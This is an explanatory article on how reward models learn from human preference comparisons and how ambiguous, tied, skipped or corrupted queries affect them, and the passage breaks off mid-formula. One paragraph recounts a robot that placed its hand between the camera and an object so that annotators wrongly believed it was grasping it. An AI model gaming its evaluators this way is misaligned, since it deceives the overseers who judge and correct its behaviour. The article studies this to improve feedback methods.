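# Ambiguous, corrupted and skipped queries in reward learning from human preferences

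## How reward models learn from comparisons, and how a query goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to maximise the total reward. Someone has to write the function that produces the rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings may roughly capture the task but still reward behaviour that its designer did not want.

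People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor demonstrate, and reward learning from human preferences builds on that ability. An annotator watches two short clips of the agent, called segments, and says which is better. Each request for such a comparison is a query. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many answers to score behaviour, and its scores serve as the agent's reward.

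### The training loop

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total of the reward model's scores. The second takes pairs of one- to two-second segments from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. The third fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. Changes in the reward model's scores change the policy, and the policy's new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

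The reward model needs new comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

Contractors needed three to five seconds to answer the average query. With 700 human answers per task, agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward on most of eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took 5,500 answers and gave more mixed results. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give. Over the same period, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Each answer therefore corresponded to nearly five minutes of behaviour,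 so a bad answer can affect much more behaviour than the clip that prompted it.

### From answers to scores

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores produce answers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players: the difference between two scores sets the probability that one side wins. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the reward model's scores over all the steps of segments 1 and 2. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers segment 1 is

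$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 0.5. If segment 1 scores 2 points more, it is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88.

Training then changes the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the recorded answers. For one query it is

$$-\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1),$$

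where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the answer and add up to 1. Take the pair with the prediction of 0.88. An annotator who picks segment 1 ($\mu_1=1$, $\mu_2=0$) adds a loss of 0.13; one who picks segment 2 adds 2.13. The pull on the score difference equals the gap between answer and prediction, so the expected answer widens the difference with a force of 0.12 and the unexpected one narrows it with a force of 0.88. Surprising answers move the reward model most, whether they are surprising because the model was wrong or because the annotator was.

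The formula uses only the difference between the two segments' summed rewards, so comparisons of equally long segments fix the reward only up to a constant per step. If both segments last 25 steps, as in the Atari experiments, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises both sums by $25c$. The difference stays the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and rescale the scores to an average of zero. A score of zero in their system therefore marks average behaviour, which may be good or bad.

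If every episode lasts equally long, adding $c$ changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If episode lengths vary, the constant can change which policy is best, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their grid world, an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the reward is shifted to plus 1 per step, the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever, and no comparison of equal-length segments could rule out this shift. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a different reason, which was that an episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals part of the task.

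The missing constant also limits what annotators can express. An annotator who says "both are bad" is judging each segment against a standard, and the Bradley-Terry model has none. It predicts 0.5 for any two segments with equal scores, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. Comparisons between good and terrible segments will push the terrible ones down the scale, but however many are collected, they can't show where on the scale acceptable behaviour begins.

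### How the 2017 experiments recorded an answer

The annotators answered with four arrow keys. Left and right chose a clip, and the system put all the weight on that clip by setting $\mu$ to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The up key meant "tie", for clips that looked about the same. The system recorded a tie as (0.5, 0.5), which trains the reward model to bring the two scores together because the loss is lowest when they are equal. The down key meant "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues describe such pairs as incomparable and left them out of the database, so the reward model never trained on them and the data don't show which queries people couldn't answer.

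The "incomparable" key had a narrower use than its name suggests. Under the instructions, contractors were to press it only when they did not understand the clips or found them hard to evaluate, and the Atari contractors were to use it as little as possible. Contractors who understood both clips and found each better in its own way had no key meant for that opinion.

The written instructions told contractors in advance how to label many doubtful queries. For the pendulum-balancing task, the instructions said to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it had left the screen, and to prefer an upright pendulum in view to one out of view. If an Atari clip began after the agent had died, contractors could treat it as average play. Rules like these turn doubtful queries into ordinary labels, and someone reading the labels later cannot tell which queries were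 doubtful.

### Five kinds of trouble

The most familiar difficulty is a query whose two segments are nearly identical. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots on answers from real users and found that the segments in many queries looked identical to the users. Hejna and Sadigh point out that people are unlikely to rank two segments accurately when they differ only slightly in the positions of a robot's joints. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) had people watch pairs of segments and pick the one that better met an instruction such as "run as fast as possible", then checked the answers against the task's true reward. The closer the two segments were in total reward, the less often the answers matched.

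This is expected under the Bradley-Terry model. A score difference of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.525 that the higher-scored option is preferred, barely better than a coin toss, so a wrong answer does little harm, and over many queries the errors tend to cancel. The harm grows when pairs with similar scores make up much of the data, and Mu and colleagues argue that this easily happens if the system selects queries on which its reward models disagree.

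A query can also go wrong when both segments are bad, because the clips may differ clearly and still give the annotator nothing to approve of. Hejna and Sadigh mention tasks in which a robot arm must move a block. Nobody can give feedback on where the arm takes the block until the arm has learned to grasp it, so an early query may show two clips in which the arm fails to pick it up.

Researchers disagree on how to record a query in which both segments are bad. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which a program answers queries from a known reward. This simulated teacher skips a query if even the better segment earns less than a set threshold, so the query produces no training example. Under the 2017 instructions, two fallen pendulums were a tie, which did produce one. The simulated teacher can apply a threshold only because it has access to the true reward. The same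 threshold can't be applied to a reward model learned from comparisons, because a constant can be added to all its rewards without changing which segment it prefers.

Two segments can also be better in different respects. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speed and safety, which conflict in driving. Suppose one car earns 3 for speed and 1 for safety, and another earns 1 for speed and 3 for safety. A reward model that adds the two scores gives both cars a 4 and predicts that an annotator will prefer each with probability 0.5, exactly as it would for two cars that each earn 2 and 2. Yet an annotator may regard the second pair as equal and be unable or unwilling to choose between the cars in the first. In the paper's terms, neither car in the first pair dominates, meaning that neither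 is better on all objectives, and a single score cannot represent that relation.

Instructions can remove such conflicts by ranking the criteria. Contractors who judged the one-legged robot had to compare how far it moved to the right first, and its height only if the distances in the two clips were roughly equal. Instructions can also settle a conflict in a questionable way. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but is still undamaged when the clip ends, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. They expect most readers to prefer the second clip, but the 2017 instructions told contractors to judge only events they witnessed in the clip, which favours the car about to crash.

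A clip may also be garbled or misleading. The clearest example of a misleading clip comes from OpenAI, where a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This fooled the annotators, and their approval trained the policy to keep doing it. Adding thick white lines to the image solved the problem by making depth easier to estimate. Garbled clips are less likely to fool annotators, who can usually see that something is wrong. They become a practical concern when a learned simulator generates the clips, and Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, note that people need high-quality clips to give meaningful feedback at all.

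Last, a person can answer a clear query wrongly. One of the 2017 instructions describes a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship, next to a clip in which an enemy ship shoots the agent. The better clip is obvious, but a person can still press the wrong arrow key. Such slips are hard to count in real data. Hejna and Sadigh let their users skip difficult queries and showed them more randomly chosen pairs, and the users still mislabelled some. However, a label counted as a mistake if it disagreed with the task's reward function, so the figure mixes slips on clear pairs with honest guesses on close ones.

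### Why "noise" is a poor name for all five

Pressing the wrong key is the only one of these problems that lies purely in the answer, and asking again, or asking someone else, will probably get the right one. The other problems lie in the query and will remain if it is asked again, although two of them depend partly on the annotator. A more observant annotator may be able to tell near-identical segments apart, and one who cares only about safety finds no conflict between the two cars. The robot hand case is awkward because the fault lies in the query but shows up only in the answer, as a confident label that is wrong.

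The literature often does not distinguish between ambiguous, corrupted and skipped queries. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for learning from unreliable preferences, lists ties, skips, short-sighted judgements and mistakes as four "noisy" labelling models, but then assumes that a corrupted label is a reversed one. *STRAPPER* (2023) uses "noisy behavior" for an annotator discarding a query because neither segment shows the desired behaviour, though this is a sensible response to a poor question. Even Lee and colleagues, who define skips by low reward, describe them in their results as skips of segments with similar behaviour.

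These errors do not affect training equally. If the reward model rightly scores one segment 5 points above the other, a reversed answer adds a loss of about 5.0. If the scores are 0.1 apart, it adds about 0.74. Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast in simulations. When the task was teaching a four-legged robot to walk, which is hard, teachers that skipped or declared ties led to better policies than a teacher that always named the better segment. Teachers that sometimes gave wrong answers often led to poor policies. The teachers were programs that knew exactly when to skip, so the result shows what well-placed skips can do, but not how well people place them.

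The right remedy also depends on what went wrong. Reversing a suspect label fixes an accidental one. If the segments are nearly identical, reversing the label replaces one guess with another, and if both segments are bad, there may be no correct preference to restore. For the two cars, it replaces one person's priorities with the opposite ones. With the robot hand, it could make matters worse. If most annotators fall for the trick, their labels agree with one another, and a filter that looks for outliers will remove the few people who noticed. Discarding the query doesn't always work either. Drago and colleagues observe that practical methods discard incomparable pairs without distinguishing unclear queries from real conflicts of aims. When there is a real conflict, discarding the answer loses information about where it lies.

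## Which answers to offer the annotator

An annotator who cannot rank two segments can report this only if the interface offers an answer for it. The simplest interface offers only the two segments, so the annotator must pick one. Other interfaces add a tie, a skip, an answer for pairs in which both segments are bad, or a scale for the strength of the preference. Each addition records information that a forced choice loses, but may also give the annotator another way to avoid a hard decision.

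### Forced choice

*R2S-Eval* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate robots from video, used forced choice. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings and were told to determine clearly which robot performed better. A forced choice records which option the annotator favored but not how confidently, so a guess looks the same in the data as a considered judgment. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, argues that annotators are forced into "subjective tie-breaking" when candidates are similar in quality, which makes the labels noisier.

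How much harm the guesses do depends on how people guess. Suppose an indifferent annotator tosses a fair coin, and the reward model predicts segment 1 with probability $P$. The loss is $-\log P$ if the coin favours segment 1 and $-\log(1-P)$ if it favours segment 2, so the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log P-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P).$$

The average loss over coin tosses is exactly the loss for a half-and-half label, so guesses move the two scores closer together on average just as recorded ties do. The only difference is that guesses add variance. When the scores are already equal, a half-and-half label gives a gradient of zero on the score difference, while each guess gives a gradient of size 0.5 in one direction or the other. The resulting error is largest in small datasets. Over 100 guesses about similar pairs, the share favouring one side will typically differ from one half by about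 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a false score difference of 0.2. Over four guesses, it will typically differ by 25 points, which corresponds to a false score difference of 1.1.

Indifferent annotators do more harm when they choose by habit than when they choose at random. If they pick the left clip 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the left clip scores 0.85 more than the right one. The system can cancel the effect of this habit by placing each clip left or right at random, but random placement doesn't help when the habit is tied to content. If indifferent annotators pick the longer of two texts 70% of the time, the reward model learns to score longer texts higher, and collecting more labels only makes it estimate this bias more precisely.

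*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected human judgements on pairs of language-model responses, and its annotators may have had a habit of favouring the second response. They chose among six answers, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no answer for "equal". They preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%), where a habit would most easily affect the choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the response read last may make the stronger impression, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings also favour the second response, so the data do not show which explanation is right.

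Under the guidelines, annotators should also prefer the shorter of two responses that are otherwise tied. This rule counters any preference for long answers and makes indifferent annotators agree with one another, but it also records a preference for brevity that those annotators may not hold.

The main argument for forced choice is that people who have to choose will look harder and find real differences. Wang and colleagues left out the "equal" option for this reason, "to reduce sitting-on-the-fence behavior". They report that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still showed a consistent preference. This is weaker evidence of real differences than it looks, because random choices can also produce a consistent preference. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and they kept only the three most similar answers. If five indifferent annotators each pick "slightly better" for a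 random side, at least three of them must agree, so the pair always shows a consistent preference. With four annotators this happens in 62.5% of cases, and with three in 25%.

*R2S-Eval* offers better evidence that people can rank pairs even when both robots fail. In each setting, 67 of the 200 pairs showed two failures. All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other, whereas three coin tosses would agree 25% of the time. Even if every disagreement had fallen on a pair of failures, the annotators would have been unanimous on 24 of the 67 in the first setting and 27 in the second. They could still compare two failures because the criteria in their instructions included smoothness, continuity and control of force as well as task completion. A reward model trained on such answers would partly learn which failures look smooth.

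### An answer for "equal"

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, added an "About Equal" option to comparisons of two robot movements. Their model of the annotator contains a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. The probability of picking option 1 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_1-R_2)}},$$

the formula for option 2 swaps the two rewards, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With $\delta=1$, the value in their simulations, two options with equal rewards produce a tie 46% of the time. At a reward difference of 3, the figure falls to 10%. Under this model a tie is evidence that the two rewards lie close together, which a forced choice can't show.

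In the simulations, the extra option reduced the number of wrong answers. In three of four tasks, the system also learned better when it used the ties than when it discarded them. However, the simulated users answered according to the same formula that the learning system assumed. Real people may choose the option for other reasons.

The user study in the same paper did not test this, because its participants had no "About Equal" button. Fifteen people compared simulated cars and ball-tossing robots, and twelve watched a real robot arm. After each forced choice, they rated how easy it had been and answered "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?" This design is still useful because it keeps the annotator's choice and also marks which choices were probably guesses.

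Annotators may declare ties often when given the option. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous language models and can declare a draw. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset were draws. Models with close ratings drew hardly more often than models with distant ones, although the usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good. The prompt mattered more. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and objectivity of the prompts in 3,000 comparisons, and the risk of a draw was 37% higher for the easiest prompts and 35% higher for the most objective ones.

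This finding is less damaging to reward learning than to model rankings. A strong and a weak model may both answer an easy question correctly, in which case their responses really are equal. A reward model can use such a tie because it scores responses, not the models that wrote them. A tie between two bad responses is harder to use, but annotators record both kinds of tie with the same button.

Designers can narrow what counts as a tie by how they word the instructions. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) permits a tie only if two robot videos "genuinely show the same level of task completion", so that ties do not crowd out informative comparisons. Its judge is a model, however, and model judges may need to be told to use ties more freely. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge pairs from Chatbot Arena and found that it struggled to identify ties, including pairs in which both responses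 were poor. A project that replaces human annotators with a model may therefore lose most of its ties even if it offers the same answers.

### Strength of preference

A graded scale records how far apart the two items seem. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, combined a scale with forced choice. Annotators picked a response and then labelled it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last label keeps the annotator's choice but marks it as weak. It doesn't distinguish an annotator who is certain that the responses are almost equally good from one who cannot check the facts and has no idea which is right.

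The strength labels were good indicators of which choices a reward model could reproduce. On the helpfulness test set, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" pairs, where chance agreement would be 50%. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the responses were more distinct. Strength labels can therefore help identify many near-guesses that can't be identified from forced choices alone.

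A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one side. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, mentions early language-model projects that used an 8-point scale.

Different groups may also interpret the words on a scale differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators chose from the same six answers as in the earlier dataset. One company managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, whose combined answers clustered around "better" for one response or the other. Another managed the multilingual annotators, whose answers clustered around equality. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses more alike.

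In the robotics user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people found a choice with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier to use than a graded scale, and they did not find the scale significantly more expressive.

### Skips, and pairs in which both items are bad

Ties and graded preferences only compare the two items with each other. The answer "both are bad" also records that neither is good enough.

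In both HelpSteer datasets, annotators can answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses are so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. In one example from the guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two responses, 8 pm and 10 pm, are both wrong by many hours. Annotators should use this answer only for such egregious errors. The projects exclude these answers from training, so the reward model gets no ranking for these pairs and no signal that both responses were bad.

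*Llama 2* had annotators of its safety data choose a response and separately label whether both responses were safe, both were unsafe, or only the preferred one was safe. In 82% of the data, the responses were either both safe or both unsafe, and the choice alone could not have shown which. For comparisons involving images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) let annotators correct errors in the response they had chosen, which helps when the better response is still wrong.

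*Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, separates garbled pairs, bad pairs and ties. Annotators score videos on three dimensions, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels. The rules first exclude pairs with black screens, severe distortion or similar flaws. They then discard a pair unless at least one video scores 2 or more on every dimension. If the scores of a remaining pair differ by 1 or less, the label is a tie. The rules can apply a quality threshold because annotators score the videos instead of only ranking them. They still have no label for a pair in which each video is better on a different dimension, although the original scores would show the conflict.

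A skip is hard to interpret without a recorded reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lets annotators skip rating a task by flagging it with a reason from a list. The flags cover personal data, tasks that need a language or coding skill outside the annotator's assignment, questions about events after July 2024, requests beyond the models' abilities (such as opening a web page), and medical, legal or financial advice. All of these mark the task itself as unsuitable. No flag covers a suitable task whose two responses the annotator cannot rank, so the annotator still has to prefer one.

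The rates that these projects report are hard to compare, because each menu counts something different.

| Protocol | Available answers | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users, in Tang and colleagues | Left, right, draw | Draw: roughly 30–40% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* | Either response, or a tie (including "both poor") | Tie: 4.25% of single-turn comparisons |
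| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Six graded preferences, "neither valid", skip | Fewer than three usable answers: under 10% of pairs; overall preference of zero: 22% |
| *Llama 2*, safety data | Graded forced choice, with a safety label | Both safe: 47%; both unsafe: 35%; only the preferred response safe: 18% |

The 22% for *HelpSteer2-Preference* is the share of pairs with an overall preference of zero, which occurs when the annotators' answers nearly cancel out. For example, two may slightly prefer one response while the third slightly prefers the other. The 22% is not a tie rate, because annotators could not answer "equal", though some wrote in their explanations that the responses were equal. The figure of under 10% combines skips with "neither valid" answers, so it does not give the skip rate on its own.

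### Does a skip button invite low effort?

Annotators who can skip queries may skip any that take thought, especially if their employer pays per query. One reason *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives for omitting an "equal" button is that annotators might use it to avoid choosing, but it does not compare results with and without the button. The same worry applies to skips, although the project did let annotators skip tasks they could not rate effectively.

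If annotators did skip every hard query, the loss of information could be serious. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove for a simple class of decisions that clear cases cannot show how a person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, so that decision does not show how people weigh freedom against public health. People would disagree about a traveller with symptoms and no test result. The uncertainty in the proof is about facts, not about which of two clips is better, so the theorem does not apply directly to preference queries. But a similar point holds for the two cars that trade speed against safety. Everyone prefers a car that is both faster and safer, so only hard choices between a faster car and a safer one show how much each quality matters.

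If the skip button is removed, an annotator who would have skipped to save time can press "left" just as quickly, and that careless choice is recorded as a real preference. A skip loses one label but is visible in the data. This favours keeping the button and checking how people use it.

One safeguard is to require a reason for each skip, so that skipping takes about as long as answering. Skipping can easily be quicker, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which asks annotators to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words but asks for no further rating once they have flagged a task.

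Projects can also compare skip rates between annotators if they assign queries at random. If people skip 5% of queries on average, a typical annotator with 200 queries will skip about 10, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 4 or above 16. Someone who skips 40 needs a closer look, and so does someone who never skips, if the queries include garbled clips that everyone else rejects.

The most informative check is to show skipped queries to other people without telling them about the skip. If they all choose the same side, the difficulty probably came from the first annotator. If they skip too, it probably came from the query. If they firmly choose opposite sides, the clips may involve a real conflict of priorities. One skip should not be enough to discard a query. *HelpSteer3-Preference* removes a pair if even one annotator calls both responses invalid. If five annotators each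 wrongly give that answer 2% of the time, the rule discards nearly 10% of good pairs. Requiring two annotators to give it would reduce the loss to about 0.4%.

### A sample instruction sheet

The sheet below is an untested illustration for a robot arm that should place a block on a shelf. It has to be short because annotators may use it for hundreds or thousands of queries, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did. It has no strength scale, which keeps each answer easy. Annotators judge whether the behaviour is acceptable separately from which clip is better, so they can still rank two failures. An undo button lets them correct wrong key presses.

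Annotators should watch both clips to the end, then press "Left" or "Right" for the clip they would rather see the robot repeat, even if the difference is small. The cases below have their own instructions.

| If this happens | Do this | What the project records |
|---|---|---|
| The clips look alike | Watch both again. Press "About equal" only if you would not mind which one the robot repeats. | A tie |
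| Both clips are bad | Press "Left" or "Right" if one comes closer to placing the block, and "About equal" if neither does. Then tick "Neither is acceptable". | A preference or a tie, with a mark that both clips fall below the standard |
| Each clip is better in its own way, and you cannot say which matters more | Press "Better in different ways" and tick what each clip does better: progress, speed or safety. | Incomparable, with the conflicting aims |
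| The picture is faulty, or you cannot see whether the gripper really touches the block | Press "Cannot judge" and choose a reason: faulty picture, hidden event, unclear task or other. | A skip with its reason, and a request for a second annotator |
| You pressed the wrong key | Press "Undo" and answer again. | The corrected answer, with a note of the change |

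## Choosing queries that people can answer

A good set of answer options lets annotators report that a query is ambiguous, but each report still uses up a query. A system that generates its own queries can avoid many ambiguous ones, because it has far more candidates than anyone could label. For example, 1,000 recorded segments make almost 500,000 pairs. The usual selection methods choose the pairs whose labels would change the reward model most, which are often the pairs that people find hardest to compare.

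### Disagreement sampling

The most common selection method with neural networks is disagreement sampling. The system trains several reward models on the same answers, each from different starting weights, so their predictions tend to agree where those answers make the preference clear and differ elsewhere. It then draws a random batch of candidate pairs, and each model predicts the probability that the annotator will prefer segment 1. The system sends the annotator the pairs whose predictions have the largest standard deviation. Hejna and Sadigh, for example, train three reward models and draw ten candidate pairs for every query they need.

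Choosing queries by how much the models' predicted probabilities disagree favors close pairs, in which the two segments have similar scores. Suppose three models estimate that segment 1 beats segment 2 by 4, 5 and 6 points. The Bradley-Terry model turns these differences into probabilities of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.007. For another pair, the models estimate differences of −1, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The estimated differences are equally spread out in both cases, but the measured disagreement is nearly 30 times larger for the close pair.

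In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues derive the general result that disagreement between models rises steadily as the true total rewards of two segments move closer together. They use an approximation and assume that each model's estimate of a segment's total reward is the true total plus a random error, and that these errors are independent and equally large for all segments.

The models' errors cannot be independent when two segments are identical, because every model would give both the same score and predict 0.5. The models would therefore not disagree. The problem arises with pairs that differ in the network's input but look nearly the same to a person. For example, a reward model may receive a robot's joint positions as exact numbers, while the annotator sees only a short video of the arm.

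Disagreement sampling produced the queries whose options looked identical to Hejna and Sadigh's users. Hejna and Sadigh added a skip button and, in the two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to close a window or a door, chose the first half of the queries at random. The budgets were only 64 and 100 queries, and every skip counted toward them.

Random selection may work almost as well as disagreement sampling. In Hejna and Sadigh's experiments with simulated answers, disagreement sampling did better on some tasks, most clearly on opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. They did not test the skip button or the extra random queries separately with people, so it is unclear how much either helped.

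The agent's behaviour also affected how easy the queries were, because a selection rule can only choose from what the agent has done. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained their reward model on ten other tasks, which led the arm to interact with objects. On the window and door tasks, their annotator skipped fewer queries and answered more accurately than with PEBBLE, an earlier system that learns each task from scratch. Late in the window task, a query from the pretrained system showed a closed window and an open one, while one from PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

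### Subtracting the annotator's uncertainty

The answer to a query may be hard to predict because the reward model has learned too little about the annotator's preferences or because the annotator is close to indifferent. Asking the query can help only in the first case. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues that added the "About Equal" button also proposed a selection rule that distinguishes the two cases.

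Let $w$ stand for the unknown reward and $y$ for the annotator's answer. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A query is worth the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(w;y)=H(w)-H(w\mid y),$$

where $H(w\mid y)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average after the answer. The joint uncertainty about reward and answer can be split in two ways:

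$$H(w)+H(y\mid w)=H(y)+H(w\mid y).$$

Rearranging gives the form that Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use:

$$I(w;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid w).$$

The term $H(y)$ is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The term $H(y\mid w)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known exactly, which is the annotator's uncertainty. This second term is subtracted, so a query scores well only if the system cannot predict the answer but the annotator can give it reliably.

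To calculate this, the system draws $M$ plausible rewards from its current beliefs. If reward $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the annotator prefers segment 1, the value of the query is approximately

$$h\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m),$$

with $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The table compares three selection rules on four invented pairs, for a system that considers two rewards equally likely.

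| Probability of preferring segment 1 under each reward | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Scoring queries only by uncertainty about the answer gives a query that both models predict is a coin toss (0.50 and 0.50) the same score as the most useful query (0.05 and 0.95). Scoring by disagreement between the models avoids that mistake but gives 0.40 and 0.60 the same score as 0.75 and 0.95. Information gain is twice as high for 0.75 and 0.95, because the annotator's answer would be more reliable.

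The subtraction in information gain works only if the system has a realistic model of the annotator. The Bradley-Terry model bases the annotator's uncertainty on the difference in reward, not on what is visible in the clips. Suppose two clips look identical, but one reward function predicts a 0.05 probability that the annotator prefers the first clip and another, equally plausible, predicts 0.95. The calculated gain is 0.71 bits, although a person could only guess. Information gain therefore removes queries on which the annotator is indifferent, but it may keep those where the annotator cannot see the difference.

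The method also needs many plausible rewards to compare. Generating them is easy for a reward with a few weights but takes much more computation for a neural network. Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty only within a small subspace of the network's weights. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, adjusts it after each answer. The system can then draw as many networks as it needs without training each one separately. Zhou and Biyik report that their method ran much faster than four alternatives and matched or beat them in how much it learned per query and how well its predicted probabilities fit the actual answers. The accuracy of the subtracted term depends on those probabilities.

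### Comparing different skills

*S-EPOA* addresses the visibility problem by making the agent's behaviour more varied. Before anyone answers a query, the agent trains without a task and is rewarded for behaving differently under different settings of a control variable, $z$, called skills. One skill might make a simulated robot hop and another make it crawl.

A second network estimates how much reward each skill earns according to the current reward model. For a pair of segments from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, the selection score is

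$$(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|)\,(1+\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)),$$

where $R$ is the estimated reward of a skill and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)$ is the disagreement between the reward models. Mu and colleagues rescale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference between the skills scores 2, while a pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the product favours pairs that do reasonably well on both. The weak point is that $R$ depends on the learned reward. Early in training, when the reward model knows little, a large estimated difference between two skills may not be real.

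In simulation, Mu and colleagues measured how often a noisy teacher could tell apart the two clips in a selected query. The teacher answered at random if the total rewards of the longer recordings the clips came from were too close. For a two-legged robot learning to run, the share of distinguishable queries rose from 24% with disagreement sampling to 46% with skill-based selection. For a four-legged robot learning to run, it rose only from 25% to 29%. Practising skills beforehand improved the four-legged robot's results under either selection method, and skill-based selection improved them further.

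Mu and colleagues also tested the queries on people, who gave 20 labels in each of three runs per method. People's labels matched the task's true reward more often on queries from *S-EPOA* than on queries from three other methods. *S-EPOA* also learned faster than other methods when a simulated teacher made no errors, so more accurate labels cannot be its only advantage. Varied behaviour probably gives the reward model more to learn from.

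### Learning from skips which pairs are clear

Practising skills requires an agent that can still act in its environment. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and predicts from annotators' skips which other pairs will be hard to compare.

Their system trains an encoder, a network that turns each segment into an embedding, here a list of 16 numbers. The distance between two embeddings should show how easily an annotator can rank the segments. Let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the embeddings of the segments in a query, and $\ell$ the distance between them. The ambiguity loss is

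$$L_{\text{amb}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}[\ell(z_0,z_1)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}[\ell(z_0,z_1)],$$

where the averages run over queries that the annotator answered and queries that the annotator skipped. Training lowers the loss by pushing the segments of clear pairs apart and pulling those of skipped pairs together.

This loss ignores which segment won. It can also overfit when there are few answers, or place all ambiguous segments at the same point. The quadrilateral loss adds the missing information by comparing two answered queries at a time. Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the preferred and rejected segments of one query, and $a'$ and $b'$ those of another. The loss is

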